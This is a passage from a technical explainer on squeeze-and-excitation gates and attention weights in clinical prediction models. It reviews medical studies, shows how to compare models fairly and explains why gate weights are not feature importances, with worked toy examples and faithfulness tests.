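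Their own experiments have the same weakness because they report accuracies as bar charts without significance tests. The retinal test set has 550 images, so an accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points, and small differences in either direction are weak evidence. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare outcomes, since a model that classifies every skin lesion as benign is 98% accurate if 2% of lesions are malignant.

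A second problem is that every network had the same learning rate, 0.000001. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and with Adam, the training method used here, a typical step moves a weight by at most about that much. With 23 images and batches of 32, each of the 300 passes through the data is one step, so a weight could move by only about 0.0003. With batches of two, it could move by about 0.004. New weights for a layer with 256 inputs usually start at random values of up to about 0.06. In the smallest experiments, the gates therefore probably stayed close to their random starting point, so those results are weak evidence about trained gates.

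The blocks' initial weights may have hurt performance. The blocks added 2,514,944 parameters to ResNet-50 and 303,104 to DenseNet-121, which exactly matches blocks with r = 16 and no biases. If these blocks were new and had random weights, their gates would have started near 0.5 and roughly halved the pretrained features. Batch normalisation can undo a uniform halving, but in a residual network the halving also changes the balance between the shortcut and the correction. This explanation is inferred from the design, and the experiments did not test it. Repeating them with gates that start near 1, as Liu and Tung did, would test it.

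Another precaution is to leave the pretrained layers alone. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) places CBAM after the last convolution for this reason. The gates then act only on the final 1,536 channels, just before classification.

The experiments therefore show that adding a block to a pretrained network and training it with standard settings can reduce accuracy, but not that a carefully trained block would.

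### Attention compared with simpler models on patient records

For patient records, a hospital could use the same network without re-weighting, or it could use logistic regression or decision trees, which need less computing power and are often easier to check. Fridgeirsson, Sontag and Rijnbeek (2023), in *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records*, compared four attention networks with two of these simpler kinds of model. None of the four is a squeeze-and-excitation network, but the study tests the broader claim that input-dependent weights improve clinical prediction.

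The data came from Dutch general practices with 2.5 million patients. The tasks were to predict:

- death within 30 days of a visit by a patient over 60 (3,836,184 visits, 1% followed by death)
- readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital (206,995 hospital stays, 9.8%)
- dementia within five years in patients aged 50 to 79 (287,208 patients, 1.6%)

LASSO is logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Among the networks, RETAIN is the closest to feature recalibration. The graph network links the items in a record and computes attention along those links. SARD is a transformer that first learns to reproduce LASSO's predictions and then trains on the real outcomes. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the AUPRC, in per cent.

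| Model | Death | Readmission | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 92.0 / 33.8 | 67.0 / 18.0 | 87.5 / 11.8 |
| XGBoost | 93.8 / 37.9 | 67.5 / 18.4 | 87.2 / 11.6 |
| RETAIN | 93.6 / 34.2 | 66.5 / 16.9 | 85.6 / 9.6 |
| Graph network | 93.5 / 36.7 | 65.7 / 16.9 | 86.5 / 8.9 |
| Transformer | 94.1 / 37.8 | 67.1 / 17.7 | 87.0 / 10.0 |
| SARD | 94.5 / 41.1 | 68.1 / 18.5 | 87.4 / 11.3 |

SARD improves on XGBoost most clearly in predicting death, where its AUPRC is 3.2 points higher and each figure has a margin of about one point. For readmission, SARD's AUROC is 0.6 points higher than XGBoost's and its AUPRC is 0.1 points higher, both within the margins. For dementia, LASSO is slightly ahead. RETAIN does worse than XGBoost on both measures in all three tasks.

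Much of SARD's advantage also came from how it was trained. The plain transformer has the same architecture, but its AUPRC for predicting death was 37.8%, close to XGBoost's, so attention alone did not beat the decision trees on that measure. Having the transformer learn from LASSO first raised its AUPRC by 3.3 points.

The study is unusual in also checking probability calibration. The networks trained with extra weight on the rare positive cases, in proportion to the ratio of negatives to positives. For death, that ratio is about 103. A model trained this way tends to multiply the odds of the outcome by 103, so a patient with a true risk of 1% would get a predicted risk of about 51%. Fridgeirsson and colleagues corrected this after training by fitting two numbers, a and b, on separate data:

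log-odds after correction = a + b · log-odds before correction

They applied the same correction to the baselines. Afterwards, most models were well calibrated for most patients, but LASSO, SARD and the graph network still overestimated the risk of death, and XGBoost underestimated it. A modeller who uses class weights with squeeze-and-excitation blocks needs the same correction, which leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as b is positive.

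To measure clinical utility they calculated the net benefit, which combines correct and false alarms at the risk threshold t above which a physician would act:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) · t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is calculated by subtracting one ninth of a true positive for each false alarm. If a model flags 50 patients correctly and 180 wrongly among 1,000, its net benefit is 0.05 − 0.18/9 = 0.03, the same as flagging 30 patients correctly with no false alarms. SARD had the highest net benefit for death and readmission. For dementia, it matched LASSO at most thresholds, and no model was better than treating nobody at thresholds above 20%.

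Earlier studies found much larger advantages for attention over logistic regression. Fridgeirsson and colleagues cite differences of 7 points and of 15 to 25 points, and suggest that the choice of inputs may explain part of the gap. When they cut their inputs from thousands to 200 or 20, the baselines' performance fell more than the networks' did for death and readmission. Giving logistic regression fewer inputs than a hospital has available therefore overstates the networks' advantage.

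These results are limited because all the data came from one database and the models used diagnoses, drugs and procedures but no laboratory values. The researchers expect that measurements would help the networks considerably. Gates on named measurements such as albumin might therefore do better than these figures suggest, but we cannot conclude that from this study.

### Recent medical models with and without the block

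Several medical papers from 2025 and 2026 report the same network with and without squeeze-and-excitation:

- Al Duhayyim, Aldawsari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid ensemble with attention-based fusion and EAOO-GA optimization*, classify lung CT scans as normal, benign or malignant with pairs of pretrained networks.
- *StrokeCT-2C5K* classifies head CT scans by type and stage of stroke.
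- *Deep Learning for Multi‐Disease OCT Classification in Clinical Retina Practice* identifies eye diseases from cross-sectional scans of the retina.
- *Evaluation of the practical application of the category-imbalanced myeloid cell classification model* sorts images of blood-forming cells into types.
- *An end-to-end pipeline for automated fetal brain segmentation and biometry* outlines the fetal head on MRI scans.

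| Task | Measure (%) | Without | With | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | Accuracy | 96.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| Stroke CT, DenseNet-121 | Accuracy | 96.60 | 98.00 | +1.40 |
| Retinal scans | Accuracy | 97.28 | 98.25 | +0.97 |
| Blood-forming cells | Accuracy | 82.63 | 82.93 | +0.30 |
| Fetal MRI | Dice score | 80.43 | 77.72 | −2.71 |

The differences range from a loss of almost three points to a gain of about one and a half. For lung CT, the block changed precision, recall and their combined F1 score by 0.1 points each. Al Duhayyim and colleagues take this as confirmation that recalibration matters, but the accuracy of their paired networks varied by 0.4 to 0.6 points between the five cross-validation folds. Their complete system reached 99.4%, of which the last 1.6 points came from a new way of weighting the networks' votes. One of the pairs contains an EfficientNet, which has squeeze-and-excitation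 blocks built in, so the version "without" them still had some.

The gains for stroke are more encouraging because they occurred in three networks. ResNet-50 gained 0.80 points. EfficientNet-B3 gained the least, 0.60 points, possibly because it already has squeeze-and-excitation blocks. These gains are small in absolute terms, since 0.60 points means six more correct answers per 1,000 test images.

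Accuracy can also improve without better detection of disease. In the retinal study, adding the block raised accuracy but not sensitivity. For the blood-forming cells, average precision rose from 67.3% to 68.2% while average recall fell from 64.1% to 63.7%, and the F1 score stayed at about 65.1%.

The fetal MRI result suggests that whether the block helps can depend on the measure and on the rest of the network, which is a reason not to judge parts of a network one at a time. The block lowered the Dice score by about as much as the score varied between folds (almost three points), though the paper marks the loss as statistically significant. It also halved a measure of the largest boundary errors, from 24.15 to 11.25. Three other additions lowered the Dice score when used alone, but all four together raised it to 85.70%.

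Some study designs cannot isolate the block's effect. Shatat, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid deep learning and YAMNet features for asthma diagnosis from respiratory sounds*, report an accuracy of 94.1% for a simple classifier and 98.6% for a network with both squeeze-and-excitation and a module that combines patterns at several scales. The 4.5-point difference is the combined effect of the two additions.

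Re-weighting could also improve the predicted probabilities. *Application of artificial intelligence based on contrast-enhanced CT imaging*, a study of predicting whether stomach cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen, found no significant differences in AUROC between attention modules. Squeeze-and-excitation had the lowest Brier score (0.079), which is the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. The paper interprets this as better calibration, but the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates patients with and without the outcome, so a calibration curve would be better evidence.

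These papers probably overstate the benefit of re-weighting, because researchers who find that a block does nothing have little reason to write a paper about it. Even so, most of the reported gains are around one point or less, and the gain from AdaCare's gates on the kidney data was smaller than the standard deviations.

### How to make a fair comparison

A modeller can find out whether the block improves a particular clinical model as follows.

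1. Choose one main measure, such as the AUROC, before training. With five measures and no choice made in advance, one of them will often favour the block by chance.

2. Keep everything else the same. *A Deep Learning-Based Decision Support System for Cholelithiasis in MRI Data*, which tests the block in a model for finding gallstones, used identical data splits, preprocessing, learning-rate schedule and number of training steps for both versions. One refinement is to try the same short list of learning rates for each version and choose on validation data, since a rate that suits a pretrained network may be too low for new gates.

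3. Give the plain model as many parameters as the gated one. The NoSqueeze control did this for images. For 64 laboratory values and r = 2, a block without biases has 4,096 parameters, so the plain model should get about 4,096 more in its other layers. A further control gives every patient the same trained gate for each feature. If it predicts as well, the model doesn't need gates that vary between patients.

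4. Split the data by patient. If one patient's March visit is in the training data and the May visit is in the test data, a model can do well by recognising the patient. The same applies to neighbouring slices of a CT scan. Fridgeirsson and colleagues made sure that no patient appeared on both sides. Any synthetic cases that balance the classes should come from the training patients only.

5. Train each version with at least five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Report all the results and not the best one.

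6. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the versions, not one interval for each. To do this, draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the visits of each drawn patient, calculate the difference on that sample, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Treating the visits as independent would make it too narrow.

7. Include a simple baseline with the same information. For records, that means logistic regression and boosted trees. For signals, it can be a smaller network. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* compares a network with 14.07 million parameters for detecting atrial fibrillation in heart recordings with SqueezeNet-1D, which has 0.90 million and, despite its name, is unrelated to squeeze-and-excitation. Across six outside datasets the small network had the higher AUROC on three, and it took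 7 milliseconds per recording instead of 262.

8. Test the final versions at a hospital that supplied no training data, and preferably at several. In the same study, the small network trailed by 0.001 on one dataset and led by 0.030 on another, so a single outside test could have given either answer. Each network was also trained only once, which leaves the effect of the seed open.

9. Check calibration and net benefit at the thresholds that physicians would use. A higher AUROC is of little use if it comes from reordering patients whom nobody would treat differently.

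### A gain smaller than its uncertainty

Suppose a modeller adds gates to a network that predicts death in dialysis patients, then trains the versions with and without gates using the same five seeds. These invented results are AUROCs in per cent.

| Seed | Without gates | With gates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1 | 81.3 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 81.4 | 80.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 80.8 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 80.8 | 81.9 | +1.1 |
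| 5 | 80.6 | 80.1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 80.5 | 81.0 | +0.5 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.91. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.41, and with five runs the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side:

0.5 ± 2.78 × 0.41 = −0.6 to 1.6

The gates may raise the score by 1.5 points or lower it by 0.5. A modeller who had run only the first seed would have reported a gain of 1.2 points. The interval also reflects only the randomness of training, because all ten models were tested on the same patients.

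The choice of patients can matter even more. *TALON*, a network for breast MRI that outlines lymph nodes and classifies which group of patients a scan came from, had an AUROC of 0.907 on 21 patients, and 0.852 with one of its gates bypassed. If the patients divided into groups of 10 and 11, there would be only 110 pairs with one patient from each group, and the drop of 0.055, though large compared with the other results in this section, would be about six of those pairs. Each patient belongs to 10 or 11 pairs, so one patient who moved far enough in the ranking could account for the whole difference.

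In the paper, the Dice score was 0.049 higher with the gate, but the 95% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.137, and the intervals for all the other comparisons also included zero. The researchers therefore describe the differences without claiming that the gate caused them. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so it would take about 55 patients, rather than 21, for the interval around a gain of 0.049 to exclude zero.

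## Reading a weight: what it says about a prediction

A gate weight is the fraction of a feature's value that a model passes on to its next layer. It is neither the feature's share of the predicted risk nor the amount by which the risk would change if the feature changed. A physician who sees a weight of 0.95 next to chloride may mistake it for either, and a model small enough to calculate by hand shows how large the error can be.

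### Weight, contribution and sensitivity

The simplest gated model for named measurements multiplies each standardised value x_k by its gate s_k(x) and by a trained coefficient w_k, then adds up the products:

score = Σ_k w_k · s_k(x) · x_k

The model adds a constant to the score and applies a sigmoid to get the risk, so the score is in log-odds. Statisticians have long used varying-coefficient models, in which a variable's coefficient depends on other variables. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes networks of this kind as similar, except that the predictors alter their own coefficients.

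For each measurement the model yields three different numbers:

- The **gate weight**, s_k, lies between 0 and 1.
- The **contribution**, w_k · s_k · x_k, is the measurement's own term in the sum and can be positive or negative.
- The **sensitivity** is the rate at which the score changes when the measurement changes: ∂score/∂x_k = w_k · s_k + Σ_j w_j · x_j · ∂s_j/∂x_k.

The second part of the sensitivity is there because every gate may depend on every measurement. Here are the weights and contributions for an invented patient:

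| Measurement | Value | Gate | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | −2.0 | 0.60 | −0.8 | 0.96 |
| Urea | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Chloride | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.019 |

Chloride has the highest gate, so a display that ranked the measurements by gate would put it first, but it makes the smallest contribution. Albumin contributes about 50 times as much because it is far from the average and has a larger coefficient. Albumin's term multiplies the odds of death by 2.6, and chloride's by 1.02.

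A gate also doesn't show whether a feature's contribution is positive or negative. If another patient had an albumin value of +2.0 and the same gate of 0.60, the contribution would be −0.96, but the display would look the same. AICare's V-shaped albumin curve is a real example.

Some clinical papers nevertheless equate the two quantities. In *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) predicted whether 736 heart failure patients would return to hospital within a year. Their model computes softmax weights for 105 named features, multiplies the features by these weights and passes the products to an ordinary network. They call each weight the feature's contribution. For one patient, sodium had the second-highest weight, 0.035, but the weight does not show whether the patient's sodium raised or lowered the predicted risk. Calcium channel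 blockers, a class of heart drugs, were among the ten highest-weighted features in 374 patients. If the data code a drug as 0 for patients who do not take it, the product for those patients is 0 whatever the weight.

Chen and colleagues also compared their model's ten most important features with those of a logistic regression and found only three in common: systolic blood pressure, platelet count and NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. This mismatch is hard to interpret because they ranked their own model's features by gate weight and the regression's by the size of the coefficient. In the small model above, these are separate quantities that are multiplied together.

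### When one value changes

To calculate the sensitivities, we need to know how the gates arise. Suppose the block has two hidden values, h₁ = ReLU(−albumin) and h₂ = ReLU(urea), and computes these scores:

- albumin: 0.7h₁ − 2h₂
- urea: 2h₂ − 0.5h₁
- chloride: 1.5h₁

For this patient, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0.5, so the scores are 0.4, 0 and 3, and the sigmoid turns them into the gates in the table. Chloride's gate is 0.95 because albumin is low, and it would be 0.50 if albumin were average. Chloride's own value does not affect its gate.

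| Measurement | Effect with gates held fixed | Effect through the gates | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.71 |
| Urea | 0.30 | −0.62 | −0.32 |
| Chloride | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

Urea has a positive contribution but a negative sensitivity. If urea rises from 0.5 to 1.0, its gate rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and its contribution from 0.15 to 0.44. But albumin's gate falls from 0.60 to 0.35, which cuts its contribution from 0.96 to 0.57, and the total score drops from 1.13 to 1.02. A physician who read urea's contribution as "high urea is raising this patient's risk" would expect the score to rise.

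Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, studied this problem for general models of the form f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where θ_k(x) corresponds to w_k · s_k(x) here. Such a model looks like a regression, but they argue that it is no more interpretable than any other deep network if θ can vary freely. They therefore add a training penalty on the difference between the model's true sensitivities and θ. With named inputs, that difference is exactly the "through the gates" column above. Its size for this patient is √(0.23² + 0.62²) = 0.66, which is large compared with the coefficients.

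A strong enough penalty makes the gates almost constant for patients with similar values, so the products w_k · s_k behave like regression coefficients for those patients. It also makes the model less flexible. *CoxSE* (2024) applies the idea to survival analysis, which models the time until an event. As its penalty increases, the explanations become more stable, and in the limit the model becomes linear, with the same coefficients for every patient. A standard squeeze-and-excitation block has no such penalty, so nothing in its training keeps the second column small.

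### How much of a gate's size is arbitrary

Suppose albumin's gate is 0.60 for every patient and its coefficient is −0.8. The model then makes the same predictions as one with a gate of 0.30 and a coefficient of −1.6, or one with no gate and a coefficient of −0.48. All three versions fit the data equally well, because the prediction depends only on the product of gate and coefficient. The starting weights and any penalty for large coefficients determine which version training produces.

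The same holds in a larger network if the layer after the gate computes weighted sums. A modeller could multiply the fixed gates into that layer's weights, delete the block and get identical outputs. The sizes of fixed weights, such as those in RobIn, therefore don't measure importance unless they are read together with the weights that follow them.

Gates that vary between patients are only partly redundant. Each can be written as

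s_k(x) = c_k · t_k(x)

where c_k is a constant and t_k(x) contains the variation. The next layer can absorb c_k but not t_k(x). If the albumin gate is 0.60 for one patient and 0.30 for another, the ratio of two survives any such rescaling. The comparison between albumin's 0.60 and chloride's 0.95 in a single patient does not.

The sigmoid limits this freedom, since a gate cannot exceed 1 and half of a sigmoid is not in general another sigmoid. But the block can nearly halve low gates by lowering their scores. Scores of −4 and −2 give gates of 0.018 and 0.119, and lowering both scores by 0.69 gives 0.009 and 0.064. Doubling the next coefficient would then almost restore the original model. For scores of 2 and 4, the same shift changes the gates from 0.88 and 0.98 to 0.79 and 0.96, so the next layer could not undo it with one coefficient.

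In Chen and colleagues' paper, NT-proBNP's weight was among the ten highest for every one of the 736 patients, which they note agrees with clinical practice. But a weight that is high for everyone is mostly the constant part, which the next layer can cancel. NT-proBNP may well matter a great deal to the model, and the coefficients after the gate would show whether it does.

### Correlated measurements and later layers

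Ma and colleagues observe that some features in patient records are highly correlated, which makes a low gate ambiguous. For example, urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose both are 1.5 in some patient and both have a coefficient of 0.5. Gates of 0.9 and 0.1 give contributions of 0.675 and 0.075, which add up to 0.75. Swapping the gates gives the same total. If the two measurements nearly always agree, both versions fit the training data about equally well, and which one the model learns may depend on its random starting weights.

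A physician could then conclude from one model that creatinine is unimportant, and from a retrained version of it that urea is unimportant. The two markers' contributions are also unreliable individually, but their sum is stable, so it is safer to report one figure for "kidney function" than one for each marker. Gate weights can't be combined this way, because the sum of two gates has no meaning in the model.

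The layers after the gate also make a weight harder to interpret. AdaCare passes its gated values to a recurrent network, and Chen and colleagues' model passes them to at least one hidden layer, so a measurement has no single coefficient w_k. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(g − 1), where g is the gated urea value. If urea is 1.5 and its gate is 0.60, then g = 0.90 and the unit returns zero, even though the gate passed on 60% of the value.

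In such a network, the derivative ∂f/∂g_k, which is the rate at which the output changes with the gated value, replaces w_k. Multiplying it by g_k gives a signed contribution, but this holds only near this patient's values, and the contributions no longer have to add up to the score.

### Gates on unnamed channels

Reading a weight this way requires knowing what the gate multiplies. For an internal channel, someone first has to find out what its filter detects, for example by collecting the images or records that produce the strongest responses. Many channels respond to several unrelated patterns, so any name given to such a channel is approximate. If the name is wrong, the explanation will be wrong even if the weight is read correctly.

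The gates may also carry little information about the particular prediction. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* compared four image categories and found that the early gates were almost the same for all four. Gates that are the same for a goldfish and a plane cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

Hu, Shen and Sun conclude from the larger differences deeper in the network that different categories rely on different channels there. This is a reasonable interpretation of average gates, but a channel with a high gate for goldfish could still lower the goldfish score, because later layers determine the sign of its effect. The gates also varied between images of the same category, especially in the deep layers, so the average for goldfish may not match the gates for a particular goldfish image.

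The last stage shows that high gates can be misleading. Most of the gates in its second block were close to one, so the block changed its input very little, but reading them as importance scores would make nearly every channel seem crucial. The gates in the final block were redundant in the way fixed gates are, because they differed between categories mainly by a modest change in scale, which Hu, Shen and Sun note the classifier could have made itself.

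Clinical modellers can run the same check by plotting the average gates for patients with and without the outcome. AdaCare's high chloride weights in patients who died of infection would be more informative if survivors' chloride weights were clearly lower.

### RETAIN's signed contributions

A network can be built so that contributions are easy to extract. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, did this for records made up of diagnoses, drugs and procedures:

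1. A matrix W_emb turns each visit's entries into a list of numbers. This step is linear, so every entry adds its own column of the matrix.
2. Two recurrent networks read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One computes a softmax weight α_j for each visit j. The other computes a list β_j of numbers between −1 and 1, which rescales each position in the visit's list.
3. The model multiplies each visit's list by both weights, adds up the visits and applies a final matrix W.

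The recurrent networks affect only the weights. Between the weighted entries and the score there is nothing but multiplication and addition, so the score splits exactly into one term per entry, plus a constant:

ω = α_j · W(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:, k]) · x_{j,k}

Here x_{j,k} is entry k at visit j, and everything before it is its coefficient. Suppose an entry's column is (1, −0.5), W is (0.5, 1) and the visit weight α is 0.3. With β = (0.8, 0.4), the contribution is 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.06. With β = (0.8, 0.9), it is 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.45) = −0.015. The contribution changes sign even though the visit weight stays the same.

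Choi and colleagues recommend using the contributions to find influential entries and the largest α to find influential visits. The second use is doubtful. In the paper's public NIPS 2016 reviews, one reviewer pointed out that multiplying α and dividing β by the same constant leaves the model's result unchanged. The softmax prevents every α from rising at once, but some can still rise while others fall. If two visits each have an α of 0.5 and every β is 0.2, changing the α values to 0.8 and 0.2 and the β values to 0.125 and 0.5 gives the same products and the same prediction, although one visit now seems four times as important as the other. The contributions do not change, because they use the product.

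The contributions also have a limit, because each one omits the entry's effect on the contributions of other entries. In the paper's example, the model put the risk of heart failure at 24.7% for a patient with several heart conditions. When Choi and colleagues added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the record, the risk fell to 21.7%. Both drugs had negative contributions. They also reduced the positive contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, although those diagnoses had not changed. This is the "through the gates" effect from the small model, and a drug's own contribution omits it because the formula holds α and β fixed. Another reviewer asked how the model could identify interactions between variables, and a list with one number per entry cannot show them.

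The experiment shows only how the model's prediction changes when the record is edited. Choi and colleagues go further and take the lower predicted risk to suggest that proper medication can help the patient.

In the RETAIN paper's own test, the model's readable structure did not lower its AUROC, which was 0.871, the same as a plain recurrent network's. In later comparisons by Ma and colleagues, the structure reduced accuracy somewhat.

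### Treating the gate as a constant

For networks without RETAIN's structure, layer-wise relevance propagation can calculate contributions after training. It distributes the output backwards, one layer at a time. In a layer of weighted sums, each input receives a share proportional to its term in the sum, so the total stays the same except for what the constant terms absorb. Gates are a problem because they multiply, and arithmetic doesn't determine how much of a product is due to each factor.

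*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) proposed giving all the credit for a prediction to the signal, the value that the gate multiplies, and none to the gate, arguing that the gate has already determined how much of the signal remains in the forward calculation. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) describes this rule as widely adopted and justifies it on the grounds that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself.

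Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) applied the rule to squeeze-and-excitation blocks in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. Their software computes the gates as usual, then treats them as constants in the backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying each signal by the output's sensitivity to that signal, with the gate held fixed. In the small model, the result is exactly w_k · s_k · x_k, which is 0.96 for albumin.

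The code is a better guide to implementing the rule from Chormai and colleagues' paper than the printed formula, which multiplies the relevance by the gate an extra time. With the formula, albumin would receive 0.58 instead of 0.96, and the contributions would no longer add up to the score.

The rule is a convention, and other researchers have chosen differently. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) objects that the rule ignores the gate's part in the result, and divides the relevance between signal and gate in proportion to their absolute sizes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) splits the backward signal equally between the two to avoid counting it twice. The earlier toy model illustrates the difference. It multiplies an albumin value of −1.5 by an inflammation gate of 0.8 to give −1.2.

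| Rule | Albumin | Inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the signal | −1.2 | 0 |
| Equal split | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| In proportion to size | −0.78 | −0.42 |

The equal split gives the same result as integrated gradients for this model. The proportional split is the least suitable for laboratory values because it depends on their scale. If a modeller doubled the albumin values and halved the albumin coefficient, albumin's share would grow even though the prediction stayed the same.

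Giving everything to the signal shows which values make up the score. It omits inflammation, even though the gate and the output would both be zero without it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) gives a mathematical justification of the rule for a standard type of gated recurrent network, but states that other rules would probably suit variants in which the signal also passes through a sigmoid. For a clinical model, it seems best to calculate both effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does this for gated layers, once with the gate frozen and once with the signal frozen, which corresponds to the two parts of the sensitivity.

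### What a gate weight supports

A gate weight alone justifies only a few claims. The table uses albumin in the small model as its example, and the last column lists what a modeller would need to make each claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model passed on 60% of this patient's albumin value at this gate | The gate weight |
| It passed on a larger fraction of albumin for this patient than for another | Both patients' gate weights, from the same trained model |
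| Albumin accounts for more of the score than chloride | The contributions |
| This patient's low albumin added to the score | The contribution, with its sign |
| The score would fall if albumin were higher | The sensitivity, or a new run with the changed value |
| Raising albumin would protect the patient | A study of treatment |

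## Testing whether the weights explain the prediction

If gate weights explain a prediction faithfully, the prediction should depend more on features with high weights than on others. A modeller can test this by altering the patient's record, the gates or the training, and checking whether the output changes as the weights imply. Most published results come from studies of softmax attention in language models, where they started a dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

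### Removing features

The most common test removes features and measures how much the prediction changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, introduced two scores for this test. Suppose a model predicts a 0.70 risk of death for a dialysis patient, and albumin, C-reactive protein and urea have the highest gate values among its 16 input measurements.

- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop in the predicted probability when the modeller removes the top features. If the risk falls to 0.40 without these three, the score is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.
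- **Sufficiency** is the drop when the modeller removes all the other features. If the risk is 0.65 with only these three, the score is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means that the top features are almost sufficient.

Comprehensiveness alone can be misleading when measurements overlap. If the model uses both urea and creatinine, removing urea may change the prediction little because creatinine carries nearly the same information. For a patient predicted to survive, the modeller should apply both scores to the probability of survival, since the top features may be the ones that keep the risk low.

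Neither score means much without a random ranking for comparison. Some models react strongly to any change in a record, and three measurements drawn at random might also lower the risk by 0.28. The whole procedure is:

```
for each test patient:
    p = model(record)
    for each ranking (gate weight, contribution, 20 random orders):
        top = first k features in the ranking
        comprehensiveness = p − model(record without top)
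        sufficiency       = p − model(record with only top)
average over patients, and repeat for k = 1, 3 and 5
```

The small model from the previous section fails this test. With a constant of −0.8, it predicts a risk of 0.581 for the patient. Removing a measurement here means setting it to zero, the average value, and letting the block recompute its gates.

| Measurement removed | Original gate | New risk | Drop |
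|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 0.60 | 0.361 | 0.220 |
| Urea | 0.50 | 0.623 | −0.042 |
| Chloride | 0.95 | 0.576 | 0.005 |

Chloride has the highest gate, but removing it lowers the predicted risk by only 0.005. Removing a randomly chosen measurement would lower it by 0.061 on average, so the gate ranking does worse than chance for this patient. Albumin ranks first by contribution, and removing it lowers the risk by 0.220. Removing urea raises the risk because albumin's gate then rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

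When a patient has repeated visits, the modeller also has to decide how many of a feature's values to replace. AdaCare's prediction uses albumin values from earlier visits too, so replacing the July value tests only whether that value matters. To test whether albumin matters to the prediction, the modeller should replace the whole albumin history.

### Patients who could not exist

A network needs a number for every input, so "removing" a measurement means replacing it, which may produce a record that no real patient could have. Haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, is usually about three times the haemoglobin level in g/dL. Suppose an anaemic patient has a haemoglobin of 7 and a haematocrit of 21. If the modeller replaces the haemoglobin with an average value of 13, the ratio drops to 1.6. No training patient had that ratio, so training did not determine how the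 network should respond to it. A large change in the output could mean that haemoglobin matters to the prediction, or only that the record is unusual.

A random ranking only partly controls for this. Random deletions also create odd records, but the top-weighted measurements may be more extreme or more closely correlated than the rest, so replacing them may distort the record more.

More plausible replacements help. Jin and colleagues describe methods for images that fill the missing region with generated content instead of blanking it out. For a patient record, the modeller can find otherwise similar patients, substitute their haemoglobin values and average the predictions. But patients with a haematocrit of 21 nearly all have a haemoglobin close to 7, so the substituted value will almost equal the original and the prediction will hardly move, even if the model relies on haemoglobin alone.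 Replacing the two together and reporting one result for the pair is safer.

Retraining the model without the measurement avoids odd records, but it doesn't show which measurements the original model used. The new model may predict just as well from haematocrit, which would show only that haematocrit carries the same information as the removed measurement.

### Changing the gates and keeping the patient

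A modeller can also leave the record alone and change the gates:

1. **Permute them.** Give each feature another feature's gate at random, run the rest of the network and record the change in risk. Repeat this 100 times and take the median.
2. **Average them.** Replace each patient's gates with the average gates over all patients.
3. **Equalise them.** Give every feature the same gate.

The small model's three gates can be reordered in five ways. Three of these change the risk by about 0.03 or less. The other two, which give albumin chloride's gate of 0.95, raise it by about 0.13. The median change is 0.03, so for this patient, which measurement has which gate makes little difference unless albumin's gate goes up a lot.

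If the output changes little, that is evidence that the gates don't explain the prediction. If it changes a lot, the output depends on the gates, but the features with high gates may not be the ones that matter most, so the modeller still needs the deletion test.

Averaging is the most relevant of the three for a bedside display. If each patient's predicted risk stays nearly the same when average weights replace the patient's own, the model is in effect using the same weights for everyone. Differences between two patients' weights then cannot explain why their predicted risks differ.

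### Retraining and simulated outcomes

If five training runs with different random seeds produce equally accurate models but different weight rankings, the ranking a physician sees depends partly on the seed. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings. It equals the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If two models rank four measurements identically except for swapping urea and chloride, which are adjacent in the ranking, they agree on five of the six pairs, and τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

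Weights can be faithful even if their rankings are unstable across models, because one model may really rely on urea and another on creatinine. The modeller should therefore run the deletion test on each model separately and compare those results as well as the rankings.

Simulated outcomes provide the known answer that real data lack. The modeller keeps the real records, with all their correlations, and generates the outcomes from a formula such as

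log-odds of death = −3 − 0.8 · albumin + 0.6 · C-reactive protein

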